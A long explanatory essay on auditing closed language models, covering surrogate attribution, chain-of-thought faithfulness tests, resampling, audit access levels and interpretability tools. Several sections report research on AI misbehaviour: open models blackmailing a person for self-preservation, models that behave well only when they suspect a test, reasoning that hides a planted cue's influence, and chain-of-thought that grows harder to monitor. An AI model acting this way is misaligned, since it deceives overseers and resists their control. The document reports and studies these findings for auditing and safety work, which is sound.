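An auditor can't tell from an average over thousands of questions whether the surrogate is right about a particular one. In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues looked for questions on which Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, was reliable.

They used a quantity that requires only the surrogate. For each question, they found the passage sentence whose deletion most lowered Qwen's log-odds for its own answer, and called the size of that drop the surrogate's support. If deleting one sentence lowers the log-odds from 6 to 1, the support is 5. If no deletion lowers them by more than 0.3, Qwen's answer doesn't depend on any single sentence.

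They then compared Qwen's most influential sentence with GPT-4o's. On the third of the questions with the highest support, the two matched 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question picked GPT-4o's sentence 63% of the time, and guessing picked it 29% of the time. On the other two-thirds of the questions, Qwen's sentence matched GPT-4o's only 47% of the time.

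Qwen did similarly well as a surrogate for the other five models treated as closed, scoring 76% to 86% on the top third. Llama 3.1-8B scored 70% to 84%. On Qwen's top third, pairs of these API models matched each other 78% of the time, so we shouldn't expect any surrogate to do much better. Selecting questions by Qwen's confidence didn't help, because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence.

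The questions in the top third are also the easy ones. Qwen answered "True" to most of them, and a passage usually states a true claim in one sentence. A "False" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal. On the top-third questions that Qwen answered "False", the match with the targets was only 53% to 68%.

The surrogate was least useful for studying mistakes. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer as the target, their top sentences matched on 66% to 80% of the top-third questions. When only the target was wrong, they matched on 40% to 49%, no better than on the unfavourable questions. An auditor investigating a closed model's error would therefore need a surrogate that makes the same error.

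Chlenski and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the appendices containing the case study and the robustness tests, and that people checked and edited them.

### What the study leaves open

All the tasks have a short list of possible answers, and the score comes from the first token the model writes. The results don't cover summaries, conversations, or models that write hidden reasoning before they answer. The closed models are also several generations old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and OpenAI's most capable recent models don't return the log-probabilities the method needs.

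Missing log-probabilities already caused trouble on BoolQ. The APIs listed only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of one answer, the other could be missing from the list. Chlenski and colleagues left out those cases, where the closed model was most confident. When they filled the gaps with an extreme value instead, the median attribution fidelity between open and closed models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. They regard the lower figure as an artefact of the filling. Open models, which have no gaps, had a median of 0.399, which supports this explanation.

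A different intervention gave a similar result. On the hardest ANLI questions, the experiment replaced the instructions at the start of the prompt with ten alternatives and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. The r² between two models' shifts averaged 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company, had a prediction fidelity of 0.840 under these instructions, but the r² for their shifts was only 0.095, so neither model was a good guide to how the other responds to new instructions.

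### Surrogates trained on the closed model's outputs

Instead of choosing an existing open model, researchers can train a surrogate to imitate one particular closed model. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do this using only the text of prompts and responses. Their method, ESCI, does not copy the target's ability to write. It trains a network to judge whether a prompt and a response belong together:

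1. Collect 20,000 prompts and the target's responses.
2. Train a scoring network to give a low number, called the energy, to genuine pairs and a higher one to false pairs. Some false pairs contain a response by a person or another model. Others combine part of one prompt with part of the response to another.
3. Train a second network, the interpreter, to pick a few prompt sentences for a given sentence of the response. The chosen sentences should have low energy when paired with that sentence, and the remaining ones high energy.
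4. Optionally, send some of the shortened prompts to the target from time to time and adjust the scoring network using the new responses.

After training, the interpreter can explain a new response without querying the target. Training took about 30 hours on two modest graphics processors. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with a text-only version of LIME that sends 1,000 shortened prompts for each explanation, so 20,000 queries would produce only 20 LIME explanations.

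The choice of false pairs made a large difference. A version that learned only to recognise the target's style focused on stock openings such as "Okay!". Given the true source of a response sentence and a distractor on the same topic, it chose the true source 57% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 95% for the combined version.

Rezaee and colleagues tested faithfulness on WikiBio, where the model writes a short biography from a list of facts. They first gave the model only the selected facts and checked whether the new text still supported the original sentence. They then removed those facts from the list and checked again. If the selection is faithful, support should be much higher in the first test. They measured support in several ways, including the log-probability of the original sentence and a separate model's judgment of whether one text implies another.

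| Method | Llama 3.1-8B, implied | Gemma 2-9B, implied | Llama 3.1-8B, log-probability | Gemma 2-9B, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |

ESCI came close to LIME on the first measure but fell far behind it on log-probability, where matching words between the facts and the biography did best. Word matching suits this task because the model is supposed to copy the facts. The comparison is less informative about tasks in which the answer uses different words from its source.

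Llama and Gemma are open models that the researchers treated as closed. The only truly closed target was GPT-4o mini, and for that model they checked only plausibility, by comparing ESCI's top prompt sentence with other language models' ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave that sentence its highest or second-highest rating 75% of the time. The paper's example questions from this test have two to five sentences, and a random choice would often pass on questions that short.

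Rezaee and colleagues say that their method, ESCI, is observational rather than causal. In steps 1 to 3, it learns which sentences tend to go with which responses. Only the optional fourth step provides data on what the target does when text is missing. If sentences 12 and 40 of a lease both ban animals, a response about pets would fit either sentence, and ESCI would have no evidence of which one the target used.

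### How far open models trail in 2026

A surrogate can explain how a closed model does a task only if the surrogate can also do the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

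The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, based on the open model GLM-5.3. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

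*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that an open model's lag is usually calculated as the time since a closed model first reached its score. This doesn't measure the open model's distance from today's best model. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. For tasks that only Claude Fable 5 can do, GLM-5.2 would have no working mechanism to study.

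The open models in the Surrogate Fidelity experiments were much smaller than the leading models in these comparisons. A stronger open model might be a better surrogate, but the study doesn't show how much better. Some of the newest open models, such as Qwen3.5, are hybrids, so their attention matrices show only part of how they produce an answer.

### Checks before a surrogate claim

Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring a surrogate's validity instead of assuming it, and testing it at the level of the claim. For a claim about which sentence in a lease determined a closed model's answer, their results suggest these checks:

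1. Measure agreement on the task in question. A surrogate that works on BoolQ may fail on leases, since the median attribution fidelity fell from 0.451 on BoolQ to 0.152 on WinoGrande.
2. Compare attributions as well as answers, by deleting the same sentences from both models' prompts. Analyse "Yes" and "No" answers separately, so that agreement on easy answers doesn't inflate the score.
3. Compare the surrogate with a simple rule, such as choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question. On the favourable third of BoolQ, the advantage over this rule was 19 percentage points, not the 53 points over guessing.
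4. Check whether the surrogate's answer depends strongly on one sentence, and whether the two models give the same answer. If they don't, the surrogate's explanation is unlikely to apply.
5. Delete the sentence that the surrogate picks out from the closed model's own prompt.
6. Repeat the checks when the provider updates the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite returned identical results in five repeat runs, but their correlation with results from two months earlier was only 0.925.

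The fifth check, deleting the sentence from the prompt, is the most direct and needs only text output. If the deletion cuts the probability of "No" from 0.80 to 0.40, a user who samples about 20 answers to each version of the prompt will detect the change four times out of five. The surrogate saves queries because the user tests one sentence instead of all 50. If the deletion changes nothing, the user still has to check whether another sentence states the same fact.

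Deleting parts of the input cannot verify claims about a closed model's heads or circuits, because models with different mechanisms can respond identically to every deletion. An open model can suggest a mechanism, but only access to the closed model's internals could confirm that the closed model uses it.

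## The model's own explanations and reasoning text

A user whose closed model answered "No" about the dog can also ask the model why. This works on every architecture because it needs only the model's text output, and it takes one request instead of the dozens or thousands that ablation takes. The reply may even identify the right sentence of the lease. But the model generates its explanation one probable token at a time, like any other text, with no guarantee that the explanation matches the computation that produced "No".

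Reasoning models also write a chain of thought before answering. This text is part of the model's input when it generates the answer, so it can influence the answer. It can still omit other influences on the answer.

### Planting a cue

Researchers usually test both kinds of text by creating a cause that they know about:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, for example B.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
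3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to D.
4. Check whether the explanation or the reasoning mentions the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the remaining cases that mention the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses another language model to check for these mentions, because searching for the cue's words can be misleading.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023. In one of their experiments, the correct answer came first in every worked example in the prompt. The models followed the pattern, but they generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

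Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the test to models that write a long chain of thought. It inserted six kinds of cue into questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the cue was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

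Young then ran the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including a hybrid from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on the model family and training method than on size. The rate was 53.9% for cues in which the user suggested an answer.

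These rates also depend on the classifier. When Young ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the user-suggestion cues, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore be due entirely to the choice of classifier.

A keyword search found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though final answers are also shorter and omit many other steps. Either way, the difference matters more for closed models that hide their reasoning, because their users see the final answers, where the cue appears less often.

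A high rate is not enough to show faithfulness, because a model could blame the cue every time. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore also count false alarms. A second model reads the reasoning and judges whether the cue changed the answer. Its score is

√(share of real influences it detects × share of non-influences it correctly rejects)

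If the second model detects 80% of the real influences and correctly rejects 80% of the others, the score is 0.8. If the reasoning always lists the cue as an influence, the second model detects every real influence but rejects none of the others, and the score is 0.

Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that passes this kind of test, and the score on planted cues rose by 35 points. When they instead trained and tested on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the second model's accuracy in predicting the answer rose by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to cues that argue against an option. Success on planted cues is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

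Some unfaithful reasoning appears without any cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign of this, in which a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. The paper found that models trained to reason at length are more faithful overall, but not entirely.

### Predicting answers to altered inputs

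A cue test works only when the cue changes the model's answer, which may happen less often with stronger models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that avoids this problem. It checks whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict how the model will answer similar questions, as a faithful explanation should.

They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no decisions based on real datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then had to predict each model's answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features. They predicted once with the original answer alone, and once with the answer and its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

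(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, it closes 0.09 of the 0.30 gap to perfect accuracy, or 30%. Across the 18 models, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide, but most of the wrong predictions remained.

Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model that wrote them, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

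In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ask a model directly whether a change to its input would change its answer. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that called a function as randomNum(10, 2). In 26 of 30 responses, it described the results as 2 to 9, although the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. They could then ask the model whether renaming the parameters would change its description, already knowing from the experiment that the correct answer was "Yes".

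An automated investigator produced thousands of such questions by editing prompts and sampling new responses. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-397B to answer them. Both improved clearly, including on planted cues not covered in their training. But on new cases they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the conversation but had no access to the model.

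Karvonen and colleagues used the same questions to test tools that read a model's internals. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate hidden states from Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B into words or labelled features. None of the tools made Claude's predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked the two as cause and effect. The study did not include attention matrices, and it excluded interventions on the model because these would come close to running the experiment itself. For this kind of question, editing the prompt, which needs no access to the model's internals, is more useful than only reading activations.

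### Whether models have special knowledge of themselves

Self-explanations would be more useful if a model had information about itself that others could not get from its behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning two models on records of the first model's past behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second model predicted them, which the paper presents as evidence of privileged access.

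Later work weakens that conclusion. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses research in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

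Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable result. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They attribute this to self-knowledge, but it could also happen because a model explains its answer using the same learned associations it used to answer, whether or not it has any record of the earlier computation.

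For the user with the lease, an explanation is most useful as a hypothesis, which they can test by deleting the sentence the model names, just as they would test a sentence picked by a surrogate. The user should ask for reasons in a separate prompt, after the model has answered. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which requesting an explanation made a model's answers less accurate, so a combined prompt may produce a different answer from the one the user wants to explain.

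### Cutting the reasoning and continuing it

Reading the chain of thought shows which steps the model wrote down, but not which ones affected the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this effect by inserting mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

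Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write the replacement text itself. Their method, resampling, measures the effect of one sentence as follows:

1. Keep the reasoning up to the sentence before it, and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence, and continue 100 times again.
3. From the first set, drop the continuations that begin by restating the sentence in other words, since these don't show what happens without it.
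4. Compare how often each final answer appears in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets have the same proportions and grows as they move apart. Suppose that half of the continuations without the sentence answer 19 and half answer 20, while 90% of those with the sentence answer 19. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

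Bogdan and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem. The chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so resampling every sentence of one chain 100 times takes about 14,400 continuations. If the average continuation is half as long as the full chain, that is about 30 million tokens.

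One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, misses this turning point because the model still has to do the conversion before it can answer correctly.

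### The same reasoning seen through attention

Because the model is open, Bogdan and colleagues could also use its attention matrices to identify which sentences mattered. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between tokens to get weights between sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, excluding its nearest neighbours. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated their attention on a few sentences.

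To compare the two methods, they used resampling to measure each sentence's effect on later sentences instead of on the final answer. For example, a sentence that planned to count the 4s in a set of page numbers raised by 0.39 the probability that a later sentence would begin the count. The rank correlation between a sentence's attention from receiver heads and its average effect on later sentences was 0.22, and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 chains.

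A third method blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. Its results had a rank correlation with the resampling results of 0.20 over all pairs of sentences and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Like other interventions, this method can push the model into states that never occur in normal use.

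| Method | Access it requires | Rank correlation with resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | Attention matrices | 0.22 |
| Blocking attention to a sentence | Control over the running model | 0.20 (0.34 for nearby sentences) |

Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But a correlation of about 0.2 is too weak to predict the effect of a particular sentence from the attention it receives. The methods agreed better on types of sentence. Sentences that plan or express doubt scored high on both attention and resampling, and routine calculations scored low. The methods disagreed about sentences that check earlier work, which received a lot of attention but had little effect on the final answer.

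The heads with the most concentrated attention seem to matter. Removing the top 512 of 1,920 lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing a matched set from the same layers lowered it to 37%. The study's main limitation is that it covers only 20 chains of thought from one model, although the results by sentence type were similar on a second, smaller model.

### Reasons that change nothing and cues that never appear

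Resampling can also test whether a reason the model states affects what it does. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) studied a scenario in which four open models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. The models' reasoning contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A model may return to a deleted idea a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. The self-preservation sentences disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Someone who read only the reasoning could have mistaken self-preservation for the motive.

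They also examined reasoning that follows a cue without mentioning it. The cue was a wrong answer that the prompt attributed to a professor. They collected 40 chains of thought in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave that answer without mentioning the professor, copied the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the cue, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Across the chains they collected, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the cue.

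The written reasoning therefore carried much of the cue's influence even though it never named the cue. This supports the argument of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. But such reasoning is little help to a reader who doesn't already know about the cue, since each sentence looks ordinary.

Macar and colleagues also found that sentences they wrote themselves, or took from another model, had little effect when inserted into the reasoning. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects. Tests that insert handwritten mistakes, as Lanham and colleagues' did, may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

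### What stops resampling on closed models

Resampling needs no attention matrices or gradients, so it would also work on a recurrent or hybrid model. But it requires the full reasoning text and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it, and providers of closed reasoning models usually offer neither. A summary doesn't show where each step of the original reasoning begins and ends, and a user can't cut OpenAI's encrypted copy at a chosen sentence.

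Writing a partial chain of thought by hand doesn't solve the problem. If the interface treats the supplied text as a finished message, the model starts new reasoning instead of continuing that text. Even if a provider lets users write the beginning of the visible answer, they still can't access the hidden reasoning.

A user can still switch off hidden reasoning, where the model allows it, and ask for the steps in the visible answer. Collecting many complete answers then shows which steps tend to accompany which conclusions. In the base-16 problem, answers that convert to decimal might be correct more often. This is only a correlation, because something else may have led the model both to convert the number and to get the answer right. The model may also solve the problem differently when hidden reasoning is on.

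The provider holds the reasoning text and could run the resampling itself. How much the results would explain depends on how much of the model's thinking reaches the text. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). OpenAI researchers expect the difficulty to grow as models become more capable, as explained by Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

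## Access to internals under agreement

Methods that use attention matrices work on a closed model only if its provider shares those matrices. Some providers give selected evaluators more access than their public APIs provide, and regulators have begun to claim access too. What an outsider can learn depends on which values the provider shares.

### From an API to the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. Black-box access lets an outsider only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as log-probabilities. White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it runs), the gradients, and fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples). De facto white-box access lets an outsider run any analysis on the provider's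 servers but not copy the model's parameters.

A provider can also share these things one at a time:

| What the provider allows | What an outsider can then do |
|---|---|
| Text in, text out | Delete parts of a prompt and count the answers |
| Raw reasoning that the outsider can edit and continue | Resample a chain of thought |
| Log-probabilities of a chosen answer | ContextCite, AttriBoT |
| Fine-tuning | Search for abilities that safety training has suppressed |
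| Attention matrices | View single heads, attention rollout, attention flow |
| Running the outsider's code on the provider's servers | All of the above, plus AT2, gradient-weighted attention, MambaLRP and activation patching |
| A copy of the weights | The same analyses, without the provider's supervision |

Access labels such as "grey-box" are not standard. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say it requires at least de facto white-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but none of the model's internals. So a reader can't tell from the phrase "grey-box audit" whether anyone looked inside the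 model. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods along with their results.

Charnock and colleagues classify inspecting attention heads as white-box access. A provider could return attention matrices without the model's weights, which would be enough for rollout. Returning the hidden states as well would reveal much more. Bhattamishra and colleagues recovered a single head's parameters by converting its attention weights back into differences of scores. An outsider with the attention weights and hidden states could in principle apply the same step to every head of a deployed model, although normalisation and position information would complicate it.

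Casper and colleagues argue that keeping the weights on the provider's servers is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. A provider can share a few weights with little harm, but outsiders may be able to reconstruct parameters if they are given products of weights and activations. It is safer to run the outsider's code on the server and release only a summary, such as one attribution score for each sentence of a prompt.

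### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that querying a model can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because no one can test every input. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An auditor with black-box access can compare the answers the model gives to self-described conservatives and liberals. An auditor with access to the activations can also check whether a classifier can distinguish the two groups using the model's internal state. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

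They give several other reasons:

- Gradients make it much easier to find inputs that break a model. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were attacks that researchers had optimised on open models and then transferred.
- An auditor who sees only the final output can't test a model separately from the filters around it.
- A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.
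- Explanations that come from changing the input often fail to identify what caused a decision, and models' own explanations tend to be unfaithful.

Only the last point directly concerns attribution. Attention matrices would not settle it, because in the comparison of surrogates, attention barely predicted the effects of deleting text. The case for white-box access depends mostly on gradients, activations and fine-tuning.

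The argument has become stronger since 2024 because models now sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test, while tools that read its activations found signs of the same suspicion 6.5% of the time.

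### Theft, confidentiality and the value of behavioural tests

Providers worry most about losing their models and trade secrets. Researchers have already used log-probabilities to work out the size of a commercial model's hidden vectors, and Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients make reverse engineering even easier. An evaluator might also leak ways around a safety filter, misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or carry know-how from one company to another. Supervising evaluators takes staff time as well.

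Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors. They propose three kinds of protection:

- **Technical.** Auditors write their analysis using a mock model and mock data, and the provider runs the finished code on the real ones.
- **Physical.** Auditors work on the provider's premises in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear facilities in a similar way.
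- **Legal.** Contracts bind auditors to confidentiality, and rules on conflicts of interest apply to them as they do to financial auditors.

They concede that no one has yet designed an interface that is flexible enough for a rigorous audit and also secure.

Another objection is that outsiders don't need access to internals. While lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

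*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box access, arguing that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The first two advantages hold, but the third is weaker if a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum and leaves open when an audit needs more.

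### Explaining attention patterns in Claude

Developers have full access to their own models, and Anthropic has published some of the most detailed studies of a closed model. Its researchers break a model's internal vectors into features, directions that correspond to recognisable concepts such as "name of an aunt or uncle". They then use circuit tracing to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each feature influences later ones.

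The first version of circuit tracing treated every attention weight as a fixed number, which keeps the arithmetic linear. The graphs could therefore show what an attention head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph had a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it didn't explain why the model attended to that word. Anthropic's researchers had already acknowledged that this missing information made the graphs useless for many prompts.

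Kamath and colleagues filled the gap by splitting up the attention score. The score is the product hᵢᵀWhⱼ, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors at the two tokens and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Suppose the vector at the second "Aunt" contains one feature with a strength of 2. The vector at "Sally" contains "name of an aunt or uncle" with a strength of 3 and "first name" with a strength of 1. If the head's matrix gives these two pairs values of 0.5 and 0.4, the score is

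2 × 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 3.8

The first pair accounts for 3.0 of the 3.8, so the head attends to "Sally" mainly because it is an aunt's name.

The procedure has three steps:

1. At every layer, train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features.
2. For each link in the graph, calculate how much of the influence each head carried. This depends on the head's attention weight and on what it does with the information it moves.
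3. For the heads that carried the most, list the pairs of features that contributed most to the score.

In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", only in those heads' attention-score computation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical aunts' names. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. Holding the other heads' attention fixed cut that number by more than half, which suggests that other heads compensate when some stop attending.

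Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study why the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. Instead, one set of heads attended from the colour in the question to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features behind these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

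The method explains attention scores rather than the final weights. If "Sally" has a score of 3.8 and the only competing token has 1.8, the softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.88. If the competitor also has 3.8, the weight is 0.5, although the breakdown of the score for "Sally" is the same. Finding out why a head ignored the other tokens still takes manual inspection. The case studies cover only a few prompts, and in one of them the part of the vectors that the autoencoders fail to reproduce hid an earlier step.

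Researchers outside Anthropic are working on the same problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable components and finds that attention scores are high when a query and a key line up within them.

Neither method would explain a whole hybrid model such as Qwen3.5-9B, because neither traces a query back through recurrent layers.

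### Reading concepts from hidden states

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study that does not use attention matrices to read a model's internal state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, turn a hidden state into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they compute

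J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

The matrix J gives the average change in the last layer's vectors when a vector in the chosen layer changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and includes each position's effect on itself and all later positions. A hidden state is read by multiplying it by J and then applying the model's usual final projection.

Suppose a hidden state is (1, 2), where the first entry is the score for "soccer" and the second is the score for "rugby". Without J, "rugby" scores higher. If J swaps the entries, the vector becomes (2, 1) and "soccer" scores higher. Correcting with J matters because middle layers may store a concept in a different form from the last layer.

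Using the lens requires hidden states, and computing J requires gradients. By default, the gradients include the effect of a change on where later heads attend, but Gurnee and colleagues got similar results when they held the attention patterns fixed. The calculation doesn't require softmax attention, so researchers could probably apply the lens to recurrent models too. The study selected attention heads to examine by their weights rather than their attention patterns. When the researchers removed the 1% of middle-layer heads that best relay these concepts between tokens, the rate at which a model reported a concept planted in its activations fell from 0.54 to 0.09.

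Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the words in the list affect what the model does. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "soccer" appeared in the list before the model named it. When they swapped the internal direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs 88% of the time.

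Another test supports Apollo Research's warning. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the list before the model had written anything. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these words, the model described the scenario as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

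The lens can only name concepts that are a single token, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it lists words without showing how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for monitoring a model. The lens also doesn't attribute an answer to parts of the input. It might show that "pets" was active when a model read a lease, but not which sentence led the model to answer "No".

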